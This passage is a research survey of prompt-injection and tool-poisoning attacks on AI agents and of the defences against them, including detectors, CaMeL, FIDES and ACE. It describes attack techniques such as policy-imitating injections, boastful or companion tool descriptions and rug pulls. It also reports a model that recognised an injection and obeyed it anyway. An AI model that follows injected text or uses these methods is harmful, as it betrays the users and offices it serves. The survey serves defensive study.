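| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
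| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on simulated attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt-based defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The tenth defence, Data Sentinel, uses the secret word. Attackers got past it every time and made the model do their task instead of the assigned one, with over 80% accuracy. The remaining two defences, which target jailbreaks, failed at least 98% of the time.

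Many of the successful texts didn't look like attacks. Some presented the attacker's task as a step that company policy required before the user's task could go ahead. Others imitated system messages. Against MELON, one text told the model to ignore the planted instruction if it was only summarising, so the second run showed no sign of the attack. A detector would struggle to flag texts that read like company policy without also flagging real policies.

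These rates don't predict how often the defences would fail in daily use. Nasr and colleagues allowed the attackers plenty of computing power, and the automated attack on the detectors received a confidence score after each try, feedback that a borrower wouldn't get from the loan office. However, a borrower could practise on another copy of the same model, and the human contestants broke every defence they faced, even with limited feedback. In a selected set of cases, at least one contestant succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors because they can stop unsophisticated attacks.

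### One attempt or two hundred

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. This is why Willison is unimpressed by products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

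In practice the attempts aren't independent. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, with strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, they succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The likely reason is that some situations resist nearly every attack while others give way easily. If situation i has its own chance pᵢ, the average over n situations is

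(1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

and the rate for one attempt no longer determines the rate for many. Take two models that each fail 5% of the time on the first attempt. If one of them has a 5% chance of failing in every situation, 100 attempts will succeed more than 99% of the time. If the other always fails in one situation out of twenty and never in the rest, 100 attempts will still succeed only 5% of the time. A buyer who sees only the first-attempt figure can't tell these models apart.

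The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 also varied widely by setting, according to figures from February 2026. VentureBeat reports that when the model controlled a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

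For the loan office, the number of attempts depends on how easily outsiders can add text to the records. A borrower with one loan might add a few notes before a clerk noticed something odd, while someone who can submit applications automatically might add thousands.

### Rates in late 2026

Newer models have much better rates than Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Most of the recent figures come from system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* give OpenAI's results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and Digital Applied (2026) give Anthropic's. ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article from a German IT company, compares models from both companies.

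| Model | Date of figure | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Indirect attacks, for example through documents | 8.5% | ctsd |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | Indirect attacks, for example through documents | 4.8% | ctsd |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | Gray Swan's test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
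| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Adaptive attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

The three results for Opus 5 show why nobody should rank models by comparing figures from different tests. Even if the 129 scenarios behind the zero result were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, and attackers don't choose their scenarios at random. OpenAI has also released a newer model since the October figure, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November.

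GPT-6 Sol did far better against direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the system's instructions, withstanding 99.99% of them. The indirect rate is the relevant one for the loan office, because the officer typing the request is honest and the danger comes from the records.

Better training may explain part of the progress. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't carry over to new ones, and that in earlier work on image recognition only training with attacks that kept adapting to the model produced real robustness. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a model called GPT-Red learns to attack through self-play and OpenAI uses it to find and fix weaknesses before release. This approach is stronger than that of most of the twelve defences, but it protects mainly against the kinds of attack that the attacking model explores.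 OpenAI reported in August that only about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, but GPT-Red had generated those attacks, and a different attacker might have found others.

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. The falling success rates suggest that attacks now take more skill or more attempts, but they don't refute the conjecture, because it concerns attacks that tests leave out.

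Tests on running systems give higher rates, though for slightly older models. For *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) installed the agent program OpenClaw on a virtual machine in spring 2026, with test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They ran 169 attacks with goals such as leaking files or transferring money. When an attack was meant to have a concrete effect, they checked for that effect, such as a sent email or a completed transfer. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Wizwand's leaderboard, *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, ranks Claude Opus 4.6 best of the five models and Gemini 3.1 Pro worst.

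Success rates differed greatly between routes. All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded against every model. For Opus 4.6, the total of 10.7% is 18 of 169 attacks, so only 3 of the other 154 succeeded, or about 2%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35 of those 154 succeeded, or about 23%. The surrounding software may be partly responsible for the group-chat failures, since a program can pass a stranger's message to the model in the place meant for the user's instructions. An office could fix that without changing the model. But most of LivePI's attacks came from ten fixed templates, so an attacker who adapted might succeed more often than these rates suggest.

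PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests newer models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor says no other known benchmark has achieved this. The company sells security services, so it has an interest in showing that the danger persists.

How often a model follows injected instructions can also depend on where they appear. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with identical injected text in either a tool's result or its description. Gemini-3-Flash followed the text 8.8% of the time in results and 74.6% of the time in descriptions, while GPT-4.1 went from 54.9% to 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that was more resistant in results was less resistant in descriptions. For most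 models, testing results alone would have understated the worse of the two rates only slightly, by a median of 1.4 percentage points. But an office that chose Gemini-3-Flash because it resisted instructions in loan records would have been badly exposed to a supplier who wrote them into a tool description.

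## Tool descriptions written to attract the model, 2025 to 2026

A supplier can get the model to choose its tool without writing any instructions to the model, because the model chooses by name and description, and the supplier writes both. The description of monthly_payment could wrongly state that the function takes the rate as a percentage, and the theorem would still hold. The supplier of an unproved calculator listed next to it could describe it as "The most accurate payment calculator, formally verified", and the model would have no way to check that claim.

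Security researchers call attacks through tool descriptions tool poisoning. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, distinguish two forms. In explicit poisoning, the description contains an order, such as to read a private file first. In implicit poisoning, it only makes the tool look better or more relevant than it is. Their example of the implicit form compares two real tools that look up programming documentation. One tool's description includes phrases such as "highest quality" and rules that push the model to use it for any question about code. A model could pick that tool even when the user had asked for the other one.

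### Getting onto the shortlist and getting picked

In a large catalogue, an attacker's tool has to reach the shortlist before the model can choose it. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, April 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack that uses a tool description with one part for each stage. The attacker can't see the target's catalogue, search method, model or requests, so they practise on an imitation. They first collect five sample requests for the task they want to capture. For the first part of the description, a language model describes a tool that would answer all five, which makes a search for similar requests more likely to find it. For the second part, a language model proposes wordings, and a stand-in for the target model chooses between the attacker's tool and four others. The best wordings go into the next round until the stand-in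 picks the attacker's tool for all five requests.

Shi and colleagues tested the attack on eight models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, with 700 requests for each of two catalogues. Adding one tool to a catalogue of 199 diverted 83.4% to 99.7% of requests, depending on the model. In a catalogue of 9,650 tools, it diverted 77.6% to 93.3%, with GPT-4o at 85.1%. The tool reached the shortlist of five for 95.1% of requests, so GPT-4o picked it about 89% of the time when it was shortlisted. Both parts of the description were necessary. On one task, the first part alone put the tool on every shortlist, but the model picked it only 5% of the time.

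Defences against injected instructions hardly helped. A model trained with StruQ still chose the attacker's tool 99.7% of the time in the smaller catalogue. The secret-word detector missed every malicious description, though there were only seven per catalogue. It failed because it looks for text that pulls the model away from its task, and these descriptions are about the task.

### Competing with equally good tools

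Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, studied a supplier who only wants more business. They gave models five suitable tools for each of ten tasks, such as weather forecasts and email validation. With the original descriptions, a tool got about a fifth of the requests on average, though the models chose some tools far more often than others. The supplier could change a tool's name and description but not its parameters. A language model rewrote both over ten rounds, and after each round it was given the number of requests, out of 100, that had gone to the tool.

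Sneh and colleagues compared this with adding the same boast, beginning "This is the most effective function for this purpose", to every description. They also tried a defence in which the model first rewrites all the descriptions in neutral language. The table shows the average share of requests that the promoted tool received.

| Model | Optimised text | Fixed boast | Optimised text, neutral rewriting | Fixed boast, neutral rewriting |
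|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 81.6% | 68.7% | 48.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.6% | 76.4% | 63.3% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 50.7% | 89.5% | 32.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 48.7% | 56.1% | 30.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.9% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 38.1% | 27.2% | 20.4% |

The crude boast worked better than the optimised text on five of the six models, so this attack takes very little skill. Rewriting the descriptions in neutral language removed most of the boast's effect but less of the optimised text's, partly because it didn't change the tool names. When the supplier optimised against the rewriting, the promoted tool's share rose again, to between 34% and 68%. Filtering out odd-looking text didn't work either, because the optimised descriptions were on average more predictable to a language model than the originals.

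These models are all at least a year old. Newer ones may be less easily swayed by attractive tool descriptions, but the paired tests from August and September 2026 showed that details such as a field name still affect their choices.

### Interfering with a trusted tool

When an attacker diverts a request to another tool, the verified code doesn't run, and the call log shows the other tool's name. Even when the model calls the right tool, an attacker can change the tool's input or output.

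Suppose an outside supplier adds a tool called normalize_rate to the loan office's system, with the description "Converts an interest rate to the format that monthly_payment requires". The officer types 6%, the model calls normalize_rate first, and the tool returns 0.065 instead of 0.06. The model passes this to monthly_payment, which returns 862.96, the correct payment at 6.5%. The payment at 6% would be 860.66. The log shows a call to the verified function with plausible arguments, and the theorem still holds.

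Li, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Les Dissonances*, tested this kind of interference on 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents. In one example, they added a tool that offered to look up stock tickers for a financial news tool. The model called the added tool first, even though GPT-4o already knew the tickers. Other added tools offered to check a result's format or explain an error. One that claimed to validate financial data raised the stock price in the data by 10%.

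Their software, Chord, wrote companion tools for each of the 66 targets and ran each set-up five times with GPT-4o. The model called a companion just before or after 50 of the targets (75%). Companions collected data from the task in 48 cases and corrupted a tool's input or output in 45. Counting a tool as vulnerable if one of the five runs succeeded is a low bar, but for over half of the vulnerable LangChain tools, a companion placed before the target worked every time.

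Li and colleagues tried four defences on ten of the tools. The most effective was a filter that uses a model to keep only the necessary tools. It cut the attack success rate from 78% to 67% for companions that run before the target and from 73% to 57% for those that run after it, but it sometimes removed the legitimate tool. The other defences check for instructions or for data unrelated to the task, and a ticker lookup involves neither.

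Explicit poisoning can also misuse trusted tools, by ordering the model to call them. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, connected models to an honest server, with tools for reading files and sending web requests, and to a malicious one whose tools mostly carried orders to leak a secret file. In July 2026 they ran 45 attacks on 18 models through 12 set-ups (11 frameworks and OpenAI's plain interface). Overall, 22.9% of runs succeeded, but most successes were calls aimed at the attacker or reads of the secret file, and only 12.1% of successes demonstrably delivered the secret. The success rate was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the attack as a prompt injection and carried it out anyway.

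The low rates for the newest Claude models are encouraging, but they come from fixed attacks that mostly contain an order the model should refuse. The description of normalize_rate contains no order, so a model that is good at refusing orders might still call the tool.

### Reviewing the catalogue

An office can keep out unwanted suppliers by closing its catalogue and having someone approve every tool. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends reviewing tool definitions as carefully as source code. A closed catalogue prevents strangers from adding tools, a step ToolHijacker depends on, and a careful reviewer should catch most orders and boasts in the tool descriptions. However, nobody can use a new tool until someone has reviewed it, and reviewers may never get to tools from small suppliers.

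Automatic checks can only partly screen tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they named another tool. Emphatic wording is also a poor signal, because Li and colleagues found phrases such as "ALWAYS USE THIS" in popular, legitimate tools.

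A reviewer also has to see the same text as the model. *Les Dissonances* describes a tool that has a harmless description in its source code but fetches a different one from the supplier's server when it starts. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) documents how invisible characters can carry text that the approval screen doesn't show. This may be less dangerous than it sounds, since an attack using Unicode encoding failed in all 209 of Shaikh and Montaruli's runs. Still, the safest approach is to review the exact bytes the application sends to the model.

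The reviewer should read the descriptions together, because normalize_rate looks harmless until someone asks why monthly_payment needs it. Rejecting duplicate names also helps. The framework Pydantic AI does this, which blocked the 14 attacks that reused a legitimate tool's name and lowered its overall attack rate to 16.6%, compared with 23% to 26% for most other frameworks. None of the frameworks deliberately checked descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli reported five related weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five and said the responsibility lay elsewhere, for example with the application that runs the tools or the users who install them. An office that wants these checks will probably have to add them itself.

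### Pinning and signing

Approval is worth little if the supplier can change the description the next day, an attack known as a rug pull. Pinning prevents this. At review, the office stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the data:

h = H(name, description, schema)

Before each session, the software hashes the tool's description again and refuses the tool if the result differs from h. If the hash function is sound, the supplier can't find a different description with the same hash.

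*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public registry of the Model Context Protocol in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or web address, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Many of these changes were surely innocent, but the registry doesn't store tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check whether the text the model reads has changed.

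Every legitimate update also breaks the pin, and someone has to review the tool again. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that suppliers had modified 32.5% of the tools in its sample and withdrawn another 22.1%. The updates may come from a minority of suppliers, since *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) found that 75.2% of servers never changed their registry entry over 89 days. Those entries contain only a short summary of each server, though, so tool descriptions may change more often.

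*ETDI* (2025) proposes signed tool definitions. The supplier signs the name, description, schema, version and required permissions with a private key, and the application checks the signature with the matching public key. This exposes impostors and any tampering in transit, and it shuts out suppliers whose keys the application doesn't trust. It doesn't ensure that the description is true, because a supplier can sign an exaggerated one.

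Neither method detects a tool that keeps its description and changes its behaviour. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked 59 real tools for eleven weeks with their version numbers fixed, and 7 of them began to respond differently. ProbeID records a tool's answers to test inputs at approval and compares them with later answers. In a trial with an agent, this reduced the tasks affected by a swapped tool from 15 of 16 to 9. It missed changes that none of the test inputs triggered. Verified code avoids this problem if the office runs its own copy, because the office can then pin the code as well as the description, and the proof covers every permitted input. If the supplier runs the code on its own server, the office still has to rely on testing.

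### Descriptions generated from the code

TRUSTDESC, a system by Ye and colleagues, discards the supplier's description and generates a new one from the tool's code. It extracts the code that the tool can reach, deletes comments, shortens long names and removes promotional words. A language model then writes the description, and the system runs sample tasks to find and delete false statements. With Gemini-3-Flash, this took about 26 seconds and cost 1.3 cents per tool. An agent completed 87.7% of 208 tasks with the new descriptions, averaged over the four models that wrote them, and 84.1% with the originals.

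The new descriptions contained none of the harmful phrases from seven published attacks. Ye and colleagues also let an attacker rename functions and variables over 15 rounds to make a tool more attractive. The tool's share of requests against an equal rival varied between 44.7% and 67.4%, with no upward trend. They interpret this as resilience, but an attacker would keep the names from the best round, when the share was well above an even 50%, though some of that peak may be chance.

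Accurate descriptions don't always lead the model to the safer tool, which is a more serious limit for the loan office. When Ye and colleagues removed the security checks from a tool, the model still picked the weakened version 41.6% of the time. An accurate description also wouldn't stop normalize_rate if it really does convert rates and only sometimes returns a wrong one. TRUSTDESC assumes the code isn't malicious. It also needs the source code, which rules out closed tools and those that run on a supplier's server.

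For verified code, the specification is a better starting point for a tool description than the source code. The precondition of monthly_payment gives the permitted range of each argument, and the postcondition determines the result. A fixed template could turn these into "Returns the monthly payment, rounded to the nearest cent, on a fixed-rate loan. annual_rate is a fraction: 0.06 means 6%." without using any of the supplier's wording. Somebody still has to write the sentence about fractions, because the formal range doesn't define what the number means to a borrower.

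### Three tools or an open marketplace

All these attacks require the attacker to get text into the tool definitions. If the loan office writes and pins all three definitions itself, a supplier can't insert a boastful description or a companion tool. There is no search step to manipulate, and one person can read the whole catalogue in a few minutes. Borrowers can still plant instructions in the records, but they can't add a tool.

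A single hostile tool in a marketplace can be enough for an attack. If each tool has an independent 0.1% chance of being hostile (an illustrative figure), the chance that at least one is hostile is 0.3% for three tools, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. Not every hostile tool will reach the model for a given request, but ToolHijacker shows that one with a well-written description usually will.

The office loses most of its advantage once it connects an outside server to the same model, even just for a calendar. The proofs remain valid, but the model now reads the outside server's tool descriptions alongside those of the verified tools. The office also loses most of its advantage if descriptions update automatically, or if the model can search for and install tools on its own.

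## Designs that keep data from giving orders, 2023 to 2026

Better training lowers the chance that a model follows an instruction hidden in a borrower's note, but nobody can show that the chance is zero. Several designs published since 2023 therefore assume that any model that reads the note may obey it. They apply the idea behind the prepared statement, which fixes the structure of a query before any value arrives. If, before a model reads the note, software settles which calls may run, the software can still store, copy and pass on the note as data, but the note can't determine which tools run.

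### Two models and a controller

Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two models. The planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, takes the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to the reader, or quarantined model, which has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools, stores each result under a name and gives the planner only that name.

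Suppose the officer asks for a summary of Ms Hale's loan record:

1. The controller passes the request to the planner.
2. The planner calls find_loans for Ms Hale and asks the controller to store the result as VAR1.
3. The controller runs the tool and stores the record. The planner learns only that VAR1 now exists.
4. The planner asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller puts the record into the reader's prompt and stores the answer as VAR2.
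5. The planner writes, "Here is the summary: VAR2", and the controller fills in the text on the officer's screen.

If Ms Hale's note contains an instruction to send a letter, the reader may well try to follow it, but it cannot call send_notice. The worst it can do is write a false summary.

Willison allows one exception to the rule that the planner never sees the reader's output. If the reader must choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is in the set and then show it to the planner. A word such as "hardship" or "dispute" from a list the office wrote can't contain an instruction.

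Willison acknowledged the drawbacks and called the solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build than an ordinary assistant and less pleasant to use, and any mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner removes the protection. A malicious summary could also persuade the user to help the attacker, for example by pasting private data into a website.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a further gap two years later. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner never sees the notes, so nobody can use them to add a call. But the reader has to extract the address, and an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The assistant then makes the calls the user wanted but sends the document to the wrong person. The two-model design protects the control flow (which calls run, in what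 order and under what conditions) but not the data flow (which values end up in which arguments).

### CaMeL: a program, an interpreter and labels

The DeepMind researchers presented their own system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it protects both flows. The planner writes a complete program before any tool runs, and a special interpreter tracks where every value in the program came from.

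Suppose the officer types, "Write to every borrower who is past due, and respond to the explanation they gave." One of the late loans is L-1187, and its note contains an instruction to send a letter about loan L-2093 saying that it has been repaid in full. The planner reads only the officer's sentence and the tool definitions. It might write this program, in a restricted form of Python:

```python
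loans = find_loans(borrower="any", status="past_due")
for loan in loans:
    reply = ask_reader(
        "Write one polite sentence in response to this explanation.",
        loan.note,
        output_type=str,
    )
    send_notice(
        loan_id=loan.id,
        text=f"Your payment of {loan.amount_due} is overdue. {reply}",
    )
```

The interpreter then works through the program:

1. It runs find_loans and attaches a provenance label to each field of each record. The label states where the value came from and who may read it.
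2. For each loan, it passes the note to the reader and checks that the answer has the declared type, in this case a string.
3. It builds the text of the letter, which inherits the labels of everything that went into it.
4. Before it runs send_notice, it checks the labels of the arguments against a policy that the office has written.

The planner has finished its work before find_loans returns anything, so the note can't add a letter about L-2093. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity. Let u be the user's request, e the trusted descriptions of the tools and d the data that the tools return. Then

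plan = Planner(u, e)

calls = Run(plan, d)

and d doesn't appear in the first line. The data can still affect how often the loop repeats, or which branch of a condition runs, but only among the paths that the program already contains. This is weaker than the guarantee for SQL, where the value has no effect at all on the structure of the query.

The reader can still do harm through the value it returns. If it follows the note on L-1187, it may return, "Your loan has been repaid in full. No further payments are due." The program would put that text into a letter to the borrower who planted the note, who would then have written confirmation from the office. The labels are meant to prevent this.

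| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed wording of the letter | The planner, from the officer's request | Anyone |
| loan.id and loan.amount_due | The office's ledger | The office and that borrower |
| loan.note | The borrower | The office and that borrower |
| reply | The borrower, through the reader | The office and that borrower |
| text | The planner, the ledger and the borrower | The office and that borrower |

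Suppose the office's policy for send_notice has three conditions. The loan number must come from the ledger or the officer. The recipient must be allowed to read the text. The text must not depend on anything a borrower wrote, unless the officer approves the letter. The letter for L-1187 meets the first two conditions, but its text depends on the borrower's note, so the interpreter stops at send_notice and shows the letter to the officer.

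Because the interpreter checks labels and ignores wording, a more persuasive note doesn't help an attacker. For the same reason, the interpreter holds every legitimate letter that responds to a note until the officer approves it. If 40 late borrowers have each written an explanation, the officer has to approve 40 letters and may stop reading them properly long before the last one. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this problem, as well as the work of writing and maintaining the policies. If the officer drops the second half of the request, the program never uses the notes, and all 40 letters can go out without approval.

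Labels also carry through verified code. If the reader extracts an interest rate from a borrower's note and the program passes it to monthly_payment, the payment keeps the borrower's label, and the policy can still keep it out of a letter.

### When the plan has to depend on the data

The main objection to fixing the plan in advance is that some requests can't be planned that way. An officer might say, "Go through this morning's notes and deal with whatever the borrowers are asking for." The right calls depend on the contents of the notes, which the planner isn't allowed to read.

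Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define a task as data-independent if at least one fixed sequence of calls and final answers completes it for all possible data, and as data-dependent otherwise. They sorted the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. About a fifth of the tasks were data-dependent, but the share was over 40% in banking and Slack and only 5% in office work.

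A CaMeL program can handle some of these tasks by including a branch for each case the planner foresees. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, can handle more of them. It keeps the ordinary loop, in which the planner chooses one call at a time and can react to results, but it controls what the planner sees.

Each value in FIDES has an integrity label, T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a confidentiality label, the set R of people who may read it. When software or a model combines two values, the result gets the more restrictive label on both counts:

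(T, R₁) combined with (U, R₂) gives (U, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Only the office may read a letter that combines two borrowers' records, for instance, because neither borrower may read the other's. The planner's conversation also has a label, which starts as trusted. When a tool returns something untrusted, FIDES replaces it with the name of a variable. After a call to find_loans, the planner receives the loan numbers and amounts, but a name such as #find_loans_0.note replaces the note.

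The planner can pass this variable to another tool or ask the reader about it. It can also inspect the variable, but that puts the note into the conversation and makes the whole conversation untrusted. A policy that requires trusted decisions then blocks any consequential call, such as send_notice, however the planner words it. A second policy lets data leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

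FIDES can also label an answer by how much information it can hold. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among k options at most log₂ k bits, but a free string has no such limit. A policy can accept an answer from a fixed set of options even if the source is untrusted, and reject a free string. In the loan office, the reader could classify each explanation as "illness", "job loss" or "other", and the planner could add the matching stock sentence. The 40 letters would no longer need approval, and the note on L-1187 could at worst put the wrong sentence into its own letter. This works only if someone has chosen suitable options beforehand. Even a single bit can do real damage if it decides whether the office waives a fee.

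Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo test because most of the tasks didn't need them. The table shows the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o with no attack. In the middle column, the planner reads everything, and the policies then block many of its calls.

| Setting | No protection | Policies, nothing hidden | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
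| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text from the planner recovers some of the performance lost to the policies, except on travel tasks. Many travel tasks use tools that the policies allow even after the planner has read untrusted text, so hiding it only makes the tasks harder. GPT-4o also mixed up variable names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

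A better model can't fix all the failures. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is exactly what an attacker wants it to do. Some successes are also doubtful. One task asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the transactions' amounts and dates but not their descriptions. It treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password, and the task counted as completed.

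In February 2026, several of the same researchers presented Prudentia in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues). Prudentia is a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and can ask a person to endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can read it once and declare it trusted, and the agent then does all ten. Without the endorsement, the user would have to approve ten separate calls.

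They also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label-based systems. Earlier papers compared the share of tasks that a protected agent completed without human approval with the share that an unprotected agent completed with unlimited approvals, although many commercial agents ask for approval before consequential calls. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asks before every such call completed 24.3% of tasks without approval, while FIDES completed 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. By this measure, labels let agents complete more tasks on their own, because they need to ask only when a call breaks a policy.

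The point about offices that already approve every letter by hand is fair. However, the study counts approvals without testing any approvers, and it assumes that they make no mistakes. An officer's endorsement covers every sentence in a note, so the planner treats any instruction the officer missed as trusted text.

### What a score of zero covers

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, ran 629 AgentDojo attacks against CaMeL, and none succeeded. On the same benchmark, Costa and colleagues counted 152 real successes against an unprotected planner and none against FIDES with its policies switched on. Without the policies, 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the planner from inspecting a malicious variable and acting on it.

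AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against the version with policies. Costa and colleagues checked such cases by hand and found that the benchmark had scored them incorrectly. Some were calls that the policy had blocked, and some were harmless messages that it allowed. In others, the attack changed some text without changing any call or leaking any secret.

Attacks on the text still matter to the loan office, because a note can falsify a summary without breaking any policy. A score of zero covers only forbidden calls and leaks, so the answers may still be false. These designs also take for granted that the user's request is honest, that the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, and that the labels and policies are right. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a poisoned description such as the one for normalize_rate.

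Using fixed attacks weakens these tests less than it weakens tests of detectors, because the protection doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack. But a benchmark can't reveal a leak that none of its attacks target. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found ways to get secrets past CaMeL's labels. The attacks are also becoming outdated. In a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 withstood all 949 attacks with no protection. They warn that stronger attacks could still succeed.

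### Planning before looking at the tools

ACE, a system presented at a security conference in February 2026, drops the assumption that tool descriptions can be trusted. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues assume that the attacker completely controls one or more installed tools, including their names, descriptions, schemas and results. ACE stands for abstract, concrete and execute, the three phases in which the system handles a request.

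In the abstract phase, a model reads the user's request without seeing the catalogue. It invents the tools it would like to have, each with a name, a description and typed inputs and outputs, and writes a program that uses them. For the question about a loan of 10,000 at 6%, the core of the program might be:

```python
payment: float = LoanPaymentCalculator(
    principal=10000.0, rate_percent=6.0, months=12
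)
```

In the concrete phase, ACE looks for installed tools that can do each invented tool's job. It first discards those whose descriptions are too far from what the plan needs. A model then decides whether each remaining pair of invented and installed tools matches, judging each pair separately, so a description that tells the model to ignore a competitor has no effect on the competitor. A description can't add a step either, so the supplier of normalize_rate could no longer get it called before monthly_payment unless the plan happened to ask for a rate converter.

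ACE then checks the flow of information before anything runs. Each tool has a clearance, and each value has a label that stays with it as it moves through the program. In one example, a plan loads bank details, labelled "financial", and sends them through an email tool that is cleared only for "personal" data, so ACE rejects the plan. For loops, ACE repeats the analysis until the labels stop changing, because sensitive data may not reach the wrong tool until a later round.

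In ACE's execute phase, each tool runs in its own container with only the permissions it needs, and software checks the type of each result. Li and colleagues tested this with two fare calculators, one of which returned an instruction to misreport the other's price. An earlier system, IsolateGPT, followed the instruction and gave the user the false price. ACE required a number from each tool, so it reported a type error for the malicious one and left the other's fare unchanged, although the type check would not have caught a false number.

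On the InjecAgent benchmark, ACE blocked the attacker's tool in all 1,054 cases and called a suitable tool in 60% to 85% of them, depending on the models. On a second benchmark, the attacker's tool ran in 3 of 2,000 trials, each time because its description fit the request. Li and colleagues reasonably don't count these as failures, but a hostile tool can still run if it offers what the user asked for. On realistic multi-step tasks, GPT-4.1 gave the right final result 80% to 95% of the time.

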